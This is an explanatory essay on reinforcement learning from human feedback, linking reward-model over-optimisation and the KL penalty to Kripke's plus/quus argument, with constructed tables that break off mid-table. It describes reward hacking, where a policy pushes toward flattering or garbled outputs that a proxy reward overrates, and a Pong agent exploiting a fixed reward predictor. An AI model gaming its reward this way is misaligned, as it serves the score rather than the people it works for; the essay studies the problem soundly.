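# Keeping a policy close to its base distribution, and whether that settles what its reward means

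## Training against a learned reward, and the sceptic's question

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, most often a language model, on people's judgements of its outputs. It suits tasks where people can recognise a good result but cannot write down a formula for one. Human labellers compare outputs, engineers fit a second model to predict those comparisons, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that its outputs score higher on this model. A well-known weakness is that labellers can judge only finitely many outputs, but the fitted score also covers every output that nobody judged. One standard safeguard is to penalise the system for moving away from the model it started as. Whether that is enough depends partly on a question from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. When someone has learned a rule from finitely many examples, what makes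 it true that the rule requires one answer and not another in a new case?

### From comparisons to a score

The policy is the system in training, treated mathematically as a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt or situation. The base policy is the fixed distribution from which training starts, usually the same model before reinforcement learning. Training maximises a score called the proxy reward, which the designers meant to express another score, the intended reward.

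Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which clip they preferred. To turn such choices into a reward they used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assigns a score r to each output y for a prompt x, and it makes the probability of a preference depend only on the difference between two scores:

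P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

This is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings estimates the chance that one player beats the other. Engineers fit the score by minimising the average of −log P over the labellers' choices, so the loss is large wherever the reward model gave a low probability to what the labeller chose.

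Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended it to general instructions and produced InstructGPT. Their reward model learned from about 33,000 prompts. For each prompt, a labeller ranked four to nine responses, giving 6 to 36 comparisons. The labels were noisy, with labellers agreeing with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on some groups of labellers predicted the choices of a new group 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they had learned from.

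Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the loss, because the formula uses only differences between scores. Ouyang and colleagues used this freedom to shift the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero. The loss contains terms only for pairs that somebody compared.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the policy receives a prompt and produces a response, the reward model scores the response, and an algorithm (here proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. Both teams subtracted a KL penalty from the score, which grows as the policy's probabilities depart from those of the base policy. This training works up to a point. Labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

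### Over-optimisation

Training can reach a point past which the proxy reward keeps rising while the intended reward falls, so the outputs get worse as their scores improve. Training beyond that point is called over-optimisation. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model improves on its training data but fails on new data of the same kind. An over-optimised policy may still score very well on new prompts by the measure it trained on, because the fault is in the measure itself.

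Nobody observes the intended reward directly, so researchers need a stand-in for it to plot the two curves. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of a human judge. It labelled up to 300,000 comparisons, and much smaller models learned proxy rewards from those labels. The design follows a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, which found that the stand-in reward first rose and then declined as the policy moved away from its base. Lambert describes a less demanding check from a 2022 study by Bai and colleagues. They split one set of human preferences in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against only one model. After roughly 150,000 training samples, the gains on that model stopped carrying over to the other. Although both models had learned from the same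 kind of data about the same kind of outputs, they scored the optimised policy's outputs differently.

Christiano and colleagues reported an early example of how such a divergence affects behaviour. In one variant of their experiment, they collected comparisons only at the start of training and then kept the reward predictor fixed. In Pong, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence. The predictor had captured part of the true reward from clips of early play, and maximising that part led the agent to play in a way those clips did not contain. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the policy changes.

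An imperfect proxy does not always cause this. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple counterexample, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. It is wrong at every output, but it ranks all outputs correctly, so optimising it does no harm. Whether optimisation does harm depends on how the proxy's errors relate to the outputs that optimisation favours. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, claims that optimisation systematically forces the policy into the region where the proxy fails to detect errors. This is what to expect when the policy can reach the outputs that the proxy overestimates most, but the constant-offset case shows that it is not true of every imperfect proxy.

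### Plus and quus

Kripke's example uses addition. Suppose that a person has only ever added numbers smaller than 57, and now faces the sum 68 + 57. She answers 125. A sceptic objects that the right answer is 5, because by "plus" she has always meant a different function, which Kripke calls quus:

x quus y = x + y if both x and y are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum she has done fits quus as well as it fits plus. If she meant quus, 5 is the answer consistent with her past usage.

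Kripke calls the sceptic's suggestion "absolutely wild", but he argues that if it is false, some fact about the speaker must make it false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out the two conditions he places on any such fact. It must establish that she meant addition and not quus, and it must show how she is justified in answering 125, rather than making an arbitrary leap. Commentators disagree over what the second condition requires. Some think meaning plus by "plus" must settle what she ought to say. Others read the condition as requiring that whatever constitutes her meaning also guides her, so that she does not answer blindly.

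The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes two senses in which 125 can be correct. It is the sum of 68 and 57, which the sceptic accepts. It is also the right reply for someone who means addition by "+", and the sceptic asks what makes the speaker such a person. He lets her recall every past calculation perfectly and inspect everything that ever went on in her mind. If she points to an instruction she once learned, such as "count out both heaps together and count the result", he replies that her past use of "count" is also finite and open to the same kind of deviant interpretation. Philosophers have proposed many other candidates for a fact that would settle what she means, from dispositions to the practice of a community.

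### What preference labels leave open

A reward model is related to its labels roughly as the speaker is to her past sums. A reading is any complete assignment of reward to all inputs that is compatible with the labels so far. We can build a new reading from an old one by keeping its scores on every output that appears in a comparison and assigning any numbers to the rest. The loss does not change, because it depends only on the scores we kept. A deviant reading fits the labels but departs from the intended reward somewhere, and there are as many deviant readings as there are ways to assign the remaining scores.

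Training still ends with one definite function. The network's architecture, its pretraining and the random choices made during fitting all help to select that function, and they often select well, or InstructGPT would not have worked. Versions of Kripke's two conditions apply to this selection. First, something must determine which verdict the designers' standard gives on an output they never considered. Second, something must justify the number that the reward model assigns to that output. The fact that the network outputs this number does not settle whether it is right.

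Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply the argument to language models in general, with the finite training data playing the role of the speaker's past usage. In their experiment on addition itself, models that had learned to add were almost perfect on numbers of the length seen in training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Six techniques from the literature increased the length at which accuracy collapsed, some of them by a good deal, but none prevented the collapse. The result shows that a learned function can depart from the intended one just beyond its data, which is the practical worry about reward models. It gives weaker support to Kripke's sceptic, whose argument would apply equally to a machine that had never got a sum wrong.

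The problem may also be an ordinary lack of evidence. If the intended reward is definite and there are just too few labels to identify it, the solution is to collect more, and an engineer who worries about a strange output can show it to a labeller. Kripke's sceptic would accept the new label and raise the same doubt about the next unlabelled case. He would add that the designers' own intentions are open to this doubt too, since they also came from a finite history. Much of the dispute is about how far an engineer needs to care about this deeper doubt.

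### Why a maximiser makes it worse

If a shop's till computes quus and the shop sells mostly cheap things, the till goes wrong only when someone buys an item costing 57 or more, and months may pass before anyone notices. But a customer who wants the most goods for the least money will find the error without knowing the formula, by trying different baskets and repeating the ones that came out cheap. He might buy a coat at 68 and a pair of shoes at 57, pay 5, and come back the next day.

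Like the till with ordinary customers, a reward model used only to predict preferences meets deviant cases only by chance. A policy that maximises the predicted reward searches for outputs with high scores, whether or not the outputs deserve them.

Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, connect this with Wittgenstein. They argue that a capable goal maximiser may find interpretations that fit a rule but that the rule's makers reject. Their best example is the "flying wedge" in early American football, in which a whole team linked arms in a V in front of the ball carrier and charged. No rule prohibited it at first, but the sport later banned it for being dangerous and dull. This example differs a little from Kripke's, because the players found a move that the rules allowed on everyone's understanding. A policy in training is similar in that it need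 not interpret anything. It only has to raise the score it gets from the reward model, and the deviance lies in how that model extends its labels.

### Four answers to one prompt

A small constructed example makes the quantities concrete. Suppose that a single prompt has four kinds of answer.

| Answer | Base probability | Proxy reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: plain | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |
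| B: careful | 0.28 | 2 | 2 |
| C: long and flattering | 0.0199 | 3 | 0 |
| D: a garbled string | 0.0001 | 10 | −5 |

The proxy is right about A and B but wrong about C and D, for different reasons. Labellers mistakenly liked answers like C, and the reward model accurately reproduces their judgement. Nobody labelled anything like D, so a score of −5 there would have fitted the labels just as well as 10 does. The 10 is an accident of how the network extrapolates from its data. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that score means the model predicts labellers would prefer the garbled string to the plain answer 99.99% of the time.

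This reward model does reasonably well on the base policy's own outputs. The proxy and the intended reward correlate at about 0.61, and the average gap between them is 0.061, of which D contributes 0.0015. An auditor who checked 1,000 answers from the base policy would have less than a 10% chance of seeing D. A policy that only maximised the proxy would produce D every time, and the gap would be 15.

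We can follow the change from one condition to the other using best-of-n sampling, a simple form of optimisation that draws n answers from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward.

| n | Expected proxy reward | Expected intended reward | Chance of C | Chance of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.32 | 1.26 | 2.0% | 0.01% |
| 6 | 2.00 | 1.65 | 11.4% | 0.06% |
| 100 | 2.94 | 0.22 | 85.7% | 1.0% |
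| 10,000 | 7.42 | −3.16 | 36.8% | 63.2% |

The proxy rises all the way down the table. The intended reward peaks at n = 6, where selection mostly replaces plain answers with careful ones, and then falls. Most of the early fall comes from C, the answer that labellers misjudged. D dominates only under much heavier optimisation.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a closely similar example, with three outputs of base probability 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Again, reward and acceptability correlate positively under the base policy, but the maximiser picks the worst output because its reward is 0.02 higher than the best output's.

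### The proposal, and two verdicts on it

If the trouble with D is that nothing in the labels supports its score, one remedy is to anchor the policy to its base so that it practically never produces D. Stiennon and colleagues give almost this reason for their KL penalty, which is partly meant to stop the policy from producing outputs "too different from those that the reward model has seen during training". In the example, D at its base rate lowers the average intended reward by 0.0005, which is negligible. The reward model still gives D the deviant score of 10, but this hardly affects what the policy does. The same reasoning doesn't apply to C, because labellers did see answers of that kind and the fault is in their labels.

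On one view, the proposal dissolves the sceptical problem, at least for this purpose. Plus and quus differ only from 57 upwards, so someone who will never add such numbers has no practical need to know which one she means. Likewise, if the policy produces only A and B, and every reading that fits the labels ranks them in the same order, it makes no difference which reading is the true one.

On the other view, anchoring only limits what the policy can gain from the reward. It still leaves open what the reward should be at D, but the designers have arranged not to depend on the answer. The drawback is that the same anchor also holds the policy back from any rare answer that would have deserved its 10. A sceptic might also ask why A and B count as safe, since almost every careful answer the policy writes is a new string of words that no labeller has seen.

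## What it means for a reward to be settled at an input

Almost every answer the policy writes is new, so a region made only of labelled outputs would exclude nearly all of them. A useful region must also include new outputs whose rank the labels fix indirectly. To define it, we start from a class of admissible readings, meaning those that also satisfy any further assumptions the designers are willing to make.

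### A definition for pairs of outputs

Fix a prompt x and two outputs, y and y′. Each admissible reading r gives y some lead over y′, namely r(x, y) − r(x, y′), which may be negative. Let L be the lowest lead that any admissible reading gives and U the highest. For a tolerance ε of zero or more:

the pair is settled if L ≥ −ε or U ≤ ε.

If L ≥ −ε, picking y over y′ loses at most ε, whichever admissible reading is intended. If U ≤ ε, the same holds for picking y′ over y. The pair is unsettled when one reading puts y ahead by more than ε and another puts y′ ahead by more than ε. The settled region for a prompt is a set of outputs in which every pair is settled. Checking only neighbouring pairs isn't enough, because small tolerated losses can add up along a chain.

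Under this definition, an output can be settled or unsettled only relative to other outputs. A set containing only D, the garbled string from the earlier example, passes trivially because it contains no pairs. We have to check whether the labels fix D's rank relative to A and B. Confinement therefore concerns a region that includes the base policy's ordinary answers.

The definition adapts a standard one from machine learning. For classifiers, *Effective Version Space Reduction for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) defines the version space as the set of hypotheses that match all the labels so far, and the agreement region as the set of inputs on which all those hypotheses give the same answer.

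Preference labels are noisy, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives every pattern of choices some probability, so we need a statistical cutoff for which readings to admit. Suppose that 100 labellers compare a plain answer with a careful one, and 73 prefer the careful one. The best-fitting lead for the careful answer is ln(73/27), about 0.99, with a conventional 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.44. If we admit every reading with a lead in that interval, the pair is settled even at ε = 0. If 11 out of 15 labellers prefer the careful answer, the proportion is almost the same, but the interval runs from −0.13 to 2.16, so some admissible readings put the plain answer slightly ahead. The pair is then unsettled at ε = 0 but settled at ε = 0.2, because choosing the careful answer gives up at most 0.13.

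### Why the test uses rankings

A stricter test would require all readings to give an output roughly the same score, but preference data can't guarantee this because they constrain only the differences between scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves all Bradley–Terry probabilities unchanged, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. For example, one reading may score answers A and B to a prompt at 1 and 2 and another at 101 and 102, and if all their scores for that prompt differ by the same 100, no comparison of its answers can distinguish the two readings.

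Training doesn't need to distinguish between two rewards if one only adds the same number to the reward for every answer to a prompt. The policy has to give some answer, so the extra number raises every policy's expected reward equally and the best policy stays the same. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show that this also holds when training includes a KL penalty. They treat two rewards as equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt.

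Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give the general condition. Let f(R) be the data that a reward R would generate in unlimited supply, and let g(R) be whatever the engineer wants to compute from R, such as the best policy. The data are sufficient if any two rewards with the same f also have the same g. Many rewards may fit the data, which is harmless as long as they all lead to the same result.

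Skalse and colleagues study agents that move through a fixed environment. They show that comparisons of possible courses of action do not constrain the reward at all on transitions that can never happen, which closely parallels the case of the speaker who never adds numbers of 57 or more. The reward on those transitions does not affect which policy is best. A language model, however, can in principle write any string, including D. Confinement is meant to make D so rare that its reward matters about as little as the reward of an impossible transition.

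A ranking omits how much better one option is than another. Labellers who always choose the better option reveal only the ranking. Skalse and colleagues show that labellers who err in the way the Bradley–Terry formula describes also reveal the size of each gap, because it determines how often they err. This requires unlimited data and errors that follow the formula exactly, and Skalse and colleagues doubt that real people's errors do.

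The size of the gaps between scores matters when a policy has to choose between gambles. Suppose three outputs score 0, 1 and 2 on one reading of the reward, and 0, 1 and 10 on another. Both readings rank the outputs alike. If the policy must either give the middle output or toss a coin between the other two, the options have equal expected scores on the first reading, but on the second the coin toss has five times the expected score of the middle output. A settled ranking therefore fixes which output is best, but not how far a policy should move from its base to produce that output more often.

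### How the region depends on the class

If any function counts as a reading of the reward, an output that labellers never compared can score higher or lower than any other output by any amount. The only settled pairs are those that labellers compared directly or that a chain of their comparisons connects, as when they prefer B to A and A to a third answer. Every new string is unsettled, even a copy of B with one comma moved.

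Engineers don't believe that a comma matters so much, and they can write this belief into the class as a smoothness assumption. An embedding represents each output as a point in space. A Lipschitz condition with constant K then says that the reward changes by at most K for each unit of distance. Suppose that the labels fix A at 1 and B at 2, that the two lie one unit apart, and that K = 2. A new output's score must lie within 2 × distance of each labelled score, which gives these ranges:

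| New output | Distance from A | Distance from B | Admissible scores | Rank against A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, lightly reworded | 1 | 0.2 | 1.6 to 2.4 | settled, above A |
| A looser variant of B | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 to 3.0 | unsettled at ε = 0, settled at ε = 0.2 |
| D, the garbled string | 5 | 5 | −8 to 11 | unsettled |

D's range contains both the reward model's score of 10 and the designers' intended score of −5. A lower K narrows the range but can exclude the intended score. With K = 1, D's range is −3 to 6, so the intended reward is no longer in the class, and further labels on A or B would not reveal this. With K below 1, no reward in the class fits the labels.

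The embedding matters just as much. Suppose D is a scrambled copy of B, and a cruder embedding records which words appear but not their order. D might then lie only 0.3 from B. With K = 2, D's range becomes 1.4 to 2.6, and every admissible reading ranks D above the plain answer, so the pair is settled the wrong way even though the labels haven't changed.

Khosravani (2026), in *Selective Prediction from Agreement*, applies this kind of definition to image classifiers. His method labels an image only when every classifier that fits the known labels and the Lipschitz bounds would give it the same label, and abstains otherwise. In a pool of 10,000 small photographs in ten classes, labelling 50 images chosen by a greedy rule forced the labels of up to 80% of the pool. Choosing the images at random reached 51%, and spreading them as far apart as possible reached 14%. So few labels were enough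 because the embedding came from a network already trained on a separate set of images of the same kind.

With a fixed class, a new label can only remove readings, so the settled region can't shrink. It did shrink in Khosravani's experiment on photographs of house numbers, where maximum coverage fell from 78% to 61% as the greedy rule's labels rose from 0.5% to 5% of the pool. The new labels also changed the trained classifier and the smoothness bounds computed from it, so the class had changed. Khosravani also proves that adding the method's own forced labels to the data removes no readings. Under these assumptions, a reward model can't extend the settled region by training on its own confident predictions.

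Simplicity assumptions work similarly. Suppose someone has a numerical concept in mind and confirms that 3, 5, 13 and 19 are instances. The concept could be all odd numbers, the odd numbers from 3 to 19, or the primes from 3 to 19. If these are the only admissible readings, 7 is settled as an instance and 9 is unsettled. If we also admit the reading "only 3, 5, 13 and 19", 7 becomes unsettled too. That reading fits the evidence, and we can exclude it only because it looks more like a list than a concept.

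### Three senses of "settled"

In ordinary use, "settled" can mean three things. The reward may be settled in fact, when the designers' standard already determines how two outputs compare, whether or not anyone knows the answer. It may be settled by the evidence, when the labels and assumptions allow only one ranking. It may also be settled among judges, when competent people would agree if they saw both outputs. The formal definition covers only the second meaning.

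Any competent judge would rank D, a garbled string, below a plain answer, and the designers would say they always meant this, but no label bears on it. Labellers misjudged C, the long and flattering answer, so every reading faithful to their choices wrongly ranks it above A and B. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns of labels like these, since a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

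The evidence can also settle a pair when judges disagree. Suppose 10,000 people compare a brief explanation with a thorough one, and 60% prefer the brief one. The estimated lead is 0.41, give or take 0.04, so the evidence settles the pair at ε = 0. The other 4,000 people preferred the thorough explanation, and none of them need have made a mistake. The labels give a precise estimate of the population's average preference, but more labels of the same kind won't show whether the designers meant their reward to express that average.

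Kripke's sceptic denies that anything is settled in fact, so neither more evidence nor more judges would answer him.

### Probability, closeness and correctness

Engineers can compute base probability, so it is an easy substitute for settledness. Rafailov and colleagues, like Stiennon and colleagues, see the KL penalty as keeping the policy where the reward model is accurate. Base probability is a reasonable guide to settledness, since labellers usually compare outputs drawn from the base policy or something close to it, but the two don't always match. C makes up only 2% of the base policy's answers, yet the labels fix its rank. Common answers can also be unsettled. An ambiguous request might receive two kinds of answer half the time each, and if nobody has compared them, the pair is unsettled.

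A kind of answer can be fairly likely under the base policy even when each string of that kind is extremely unlikely. B, as a kind of answer, has a base probability of 28%. But if a particular careful answer is 200 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and the base policy gives each token a probability of one half, the whole string has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. A rule that admitted only high-probability strings would therefore reject almost every good answer. The rule has to use the probabilities of kinds of answer instead, and somebody has to decide what counts as a kind.

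The weaker condition that an output have a base probability above zero excludes almost nothing, because a language model normally gives every possible string such a probability. A sampler can find D, which has a base probability of 0.0001, but D is far too rare for labellers to have judged it.

Closeness to labelled data helps only if the chosen distance reflects what matters for the reward. "Take these tablets with alcohol" and "Do not take these tablets with alcohol" differ by only two words, but one of them may be dangerous advice. Similarly, 57 + 1 is close to 56 + 1, but plus and quus agree on 56 + 1 and differ on 57 + 1. The reward for an output far from all labelled examples can still be settled if every admissible reading gives that output the same reward. An answer in a language the labellers never saw would be an example, if the designers assume that translation doesn't change the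 reward.

Whether a reward is settled is also a separate question from whether it is correct. The labels settle C's rank, but that rank is wrong. D's reward is not settled, but the network could still have scored it correctly, at −5, by luck. Khosravani makes the same distinction for his classifiers. His guarantee is that all the admissible classifiers agree, and he needs further assumptions, such as that the classes are well separated in the embedding, to conclude that the label they agree on is true.

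### Core, penumbra and open texture

Lawyers have long had to apply rules to cases that nobody had in mind. In a 1958 article, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but less clearly bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart called the clear cases the "core of settled meaning" and the debatable ones the penumbra. He argued that a judge can't deduce the answer to a penumbral case from the word "vehicle" and has to decide partly on other grounds, such as what the rule is for. He denied that penumbral cases put the core in doubt.

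Lon Fuller replied the same year with the example of citizens who want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any ordinary standard, but it isn't obvious that the rule forbids the memorial. Resembling the standard examples of a word doesn't put a case in the core if the rule's purpose is absent. Badea and Artus take a similar view of rules given to machines, arguing that values outside a rule guide how people apply it. They add that a new case can teach people what they value. Followers of American football, for example, may not have realised how much they cared about skill and variety in the game until they saw the flying wedge.

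Hart's penumbra has a counterpart in the philosophy of language. Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" in a 1945 paper on verifiability. One of his examples is an animal that looks and behaves like a cat but later grows to a gigantic size. Our rules for using "cat" don't cover this case. Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness, which people can reduce by adopting more precise rules. Open texture remains however precise the rules become, because nobody can foresee every strange case.

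The distinction affects what an engineer can learn from another label. If we set aside Kripke's sceptic, an engineer who asks a labeller about D discovers a verdict that the designers' standard already contained. When the engineer asks about a case like Waismann's cat, the labeller may be making a new decision, as a judge does in the penumbra. If so, the label settles the case from then on, but it doesn't show what the designers meant all along.

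Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, uses the term "model splintering" for a related problem. A concept that works well in familiar situations can become unclear in new ones, because features that used to occur together no longer do. For example, people may once have valued "honour" as a single thing and later divided it into several more specific ideas. There is then no obvious way to extend a reward that includes a term for honour. Armstrong has also worked on how a system might extend a concept when this happens. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an interview, he describes a continuum of cases. At one end is a repainted car, where there is a single trivial way to extend the concept, and at the other are changes in the basic description of the world that leave no clear answer. In the terms used here, the repainted car is settled under any sensible class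 of readings, while at the far end there may not yet be a correct reading for evidence to identify.

### Asking a person, or keeping to the narrow reading

A system that can recognise an unsettled case could ask a person about it. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call the problem of recognising such cases inductive ambiguity identification. They illustrate it with a well-known parable about a network trained to tell American tanks from Soviet ones. All the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on sunny days and all those of American tanks on cloudy days, so tank type and brightness both fitted every label, and the network learned to sort by brightness. A better system would have detected that it had no picture of a Soviet tank on a cloudy day and asked about one.

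Taylor and colleagues discuss a 2008 framework called KWIK learning, short for "knows what it knows". The learner keeps every hypothesis that is still plausible and answers only when all of them agree. Otherwise it outputs a special symbol, and a person supplies the label. Under certain conditions the learner makes no serious errors and outputs this symbol only a limited number of times. The learner doesn't need new cases to resemble old ones statistically, which matters here because a policy in training changes the outputs that its reward model receives.

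The guarantee depends on realisability, the assumption that one of the learner's hypotheses is correct. This assumption fails at C, because every hypothesis consistent with the labels ranks C too high. Since these hypotheses don't disagree about C, the learner never queries it. In 2016, efficient algorithms were also known only for simple hypothesis classes, such as small finite sets, which are much simpler than the set of functions a large neural network can represent.

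A system can also keep to a narrow interpretation instead of asking. Taylor and colleagues list "conservative concepts" as a separate research area, which aims to train classifiers that exclude highly atypical examples and edge cases but remain useful. In the number example, a conservative learner would reject 1,000,001 even though it is odd, and might reject 9 as well. A rule that accepts only 3, 5, 13 and 19 would be even more cautious, but it couldn't find a fifth instance. The four examples alone don't determine how narrow the concept should be, so someone has to choose.

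Yudkowsky's favourite test case is a machine that must make a safe-to-eat burrito after seeing a few examples. In an exchange on Arbital, an explanatory website, a commenter suggested using a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean. The machine would make whatever is most likely to be a burrito, rather than whatever is most burrito-like. Yudkowsky wasn't sure this was the same as conservatism. The suggestion resembles staying within the settled region, since it favours an object that counts as a burrito on nearly every reading. But as the commenter acknowledged, it depends on having a good distribution over meanings. If none of the readings rules out poison, a poisoned burrito can qualify on all of them.

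### Almost every new input lies outside the data

One could try to avoid these choices by saying that a reward is reliable "inside the data" and unreliable outside. The convex hull defines "inside" geometrically. In two dimensions, the hull of a set of points is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them, and the idea extends to any number of dimensions. Under this definition, interpolation means predicting inside the hull of the training data, and extrapolation means predicting outside it.

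*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) shows why this boundary is of little use for modern models. It cites a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull of N earlier ones tends to 1 if N exceeds 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is smaller. At d = 100 the threshold is about 11 trillion points. InstructGPT's labellers ranked at most about 300,000 responses for its reward model, and language models represent text in far more than 100 dimensions. The comparison is rough, because the theorem describes a limit and an idealised distribution, but the threshold at d = 100 is already tens of millions of times the number of ranked responses.

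The reason is that a point lies outside the hull if it is more extreme than every data point in even one direction, and a space of many dimensions has many directions. The problem can remain even when the data fill only a thin, curved part of the space, as realistic data do. When Balestriero and colleagues tested points from a one-dimensional curve that winds through several dimensions, the number of points needed still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the curve.

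Learned embeddings didn't remove the problem either. Balestriero and colleagues randomly selected dimensions from a pretrained network's 512-dimensional embedding of a standard set of small photographs. With 10 dimensions, 92% of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images, compared with 21% for 20 dimensions and 0% for 30. Networks still classify such images very well, so they conclude that lying inside or outside the hull is not a good indicator of how well a model generalises.

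If the settled region had to lie inside the hull, it would exclude almost all of the policy's new answers, good or bad, including both a lightly reworded B and the garbled D. *Over-parameterization* (2022) agrees that test images fall outside the hull of the training images but calls the extrapolation "significant yet limited". This suggests asking how far outside the hull an input lies, and in which directions.

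Researchers in other fields who optimise over learned functions have met the same difficulty. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) discusses methods that restrict an optimiser to a "validity domain", a region where the learned function should be trustworthy. One candidate is the hull of the data. This may be too conservative in high dimensions, and one remedy is to enlarge it by a margin. The engineer must then choose the margin's size and the space in which to measure it. A margin measured in word counts would admit the scrambled copy of B, while one measured in an embedding sensitive to word order might not.

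Engineers often train several reward models on the same labels instead of choosing a distance by hand, and treat disagreement among the models as a sign that an output's reward is unsettled. The models' shared architecture and training then largely determine which new outputs count as similar to the labelled ones, as the distance did. Both standards of similarity come from something other than the labels, and Kripke's sceptic can ask what makes either one right.

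## What a KL penalty keeps out, and what it lets through

A KL penalty compares the policy's probabilities with the base policy's and doesn't use the labels. It therefore depends only on how much more often the policy produces an output than the base policy did, not on whether the labels determine that output's rank. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the penalty as the most popular way of restraining RLHF as of 2026, so it matters how well rarity under the base policy indicates doubt about the reward.

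### The policy that the penalty selects

For a given prompt, let π(y) be the policy's probability of output y and π₀(y) the base policy's. The KL divergence between them is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π₀(y)]

This is the average log ratio of the two probabilities, taken over the policy's own outputs. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Training maximises

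J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖π₀)

where r is the proxy reward and β is the price of one nat, in units of reward. To find the best policy, we define a new distribution:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Z just makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln[π\*(y)/π₀(y)] + β ln Z. If we substitute this into J, the terms in π₀ cancel and leave

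J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π\*)

The policy can't change Z, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest when π equals π\*. The best policy multiplies each base probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. For any two outputs, the odds between them change by a factor that depends only on the difference between their scores:

π\*(y) / π\*(y′) = [π₀(y) / π₀(y′)] × exp([r(y) − r(y′)] / β)

An output with a base probability of exactly zero stays at zero, because no multiplier can raise it. But a language model gives nearly every string some probability, so in practice a high enough score can make such a string likely, however rare it was under the base model.

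### The base policy as a prior

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out that this formula has the form of Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how strongly the evidence favours it, then rescales. In this formula, the base policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the strength of the evidence, and the best policy is the posterior. Training amounts to variational inference, which approximates a posterior by minimising a KL divergence, as in the last expression for J above.

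On this view, training would need the penalty even with a perfect reward. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring output, which Korbak and colleagues call distribution collapse. A chatbot trained without the penalty would answer a request for a poem with the same poem every time.

The Bayesian interpretation also shows what goes wrong with D, the garbled string from the four-answer example. At β = 1, D's 9-point lead over the plain answer A counts as evidence of e⁹, or about 8,100 to 1. The prior odds are 7,000 to 1 against D, so the posterior odds are about 1.16 to 1 in its favour. Someone reading an instrument outside its calibrated range would give the reading less weight. But the formula uses the same β for D as for A and B, although labels support only the scores of A and B.

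Korbak and colleagues separate two tasks that RL combines: choosing a target distribution and approximating it. D is a fault in the target, so approximating it better would only make the policy produce D more reliably. For a chatbot that must never swear, they describe a different kind of target, which gives every string containing a swear word zero probability and leaves the relative probabilities of all other strings unchanged. This target requires a rule that recognises the forbidden strings, and nobody has written such a rule for unanticipated outputs. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that the Bayesian view offers little guidance on how to set β.

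### The four answers under a penalty

The four answers have proxy rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 10, and intended rewards of 1, 2, 0 and −5. The table gives the best policy for two values of β.

| Answer | Base × exp(r/β) at β = 1 | Share | Base × exp(r/β) at β = 2.5 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: plain | 0.70 × 2.718 = 1.903 | 28.9% | 0.70 × 1.492 = 1.044 | 60.1% |
| B: careful | 0.28 × 7.389 = 2.069 | 31.5% | 0.28 × 2.226 = 0.623 | 35.8% |
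| C: long and flattering | 0.0199 × 20.09 = 0.400 | 6.1% | 0.0199 × 3.320 = 0.066 | 3.8% |
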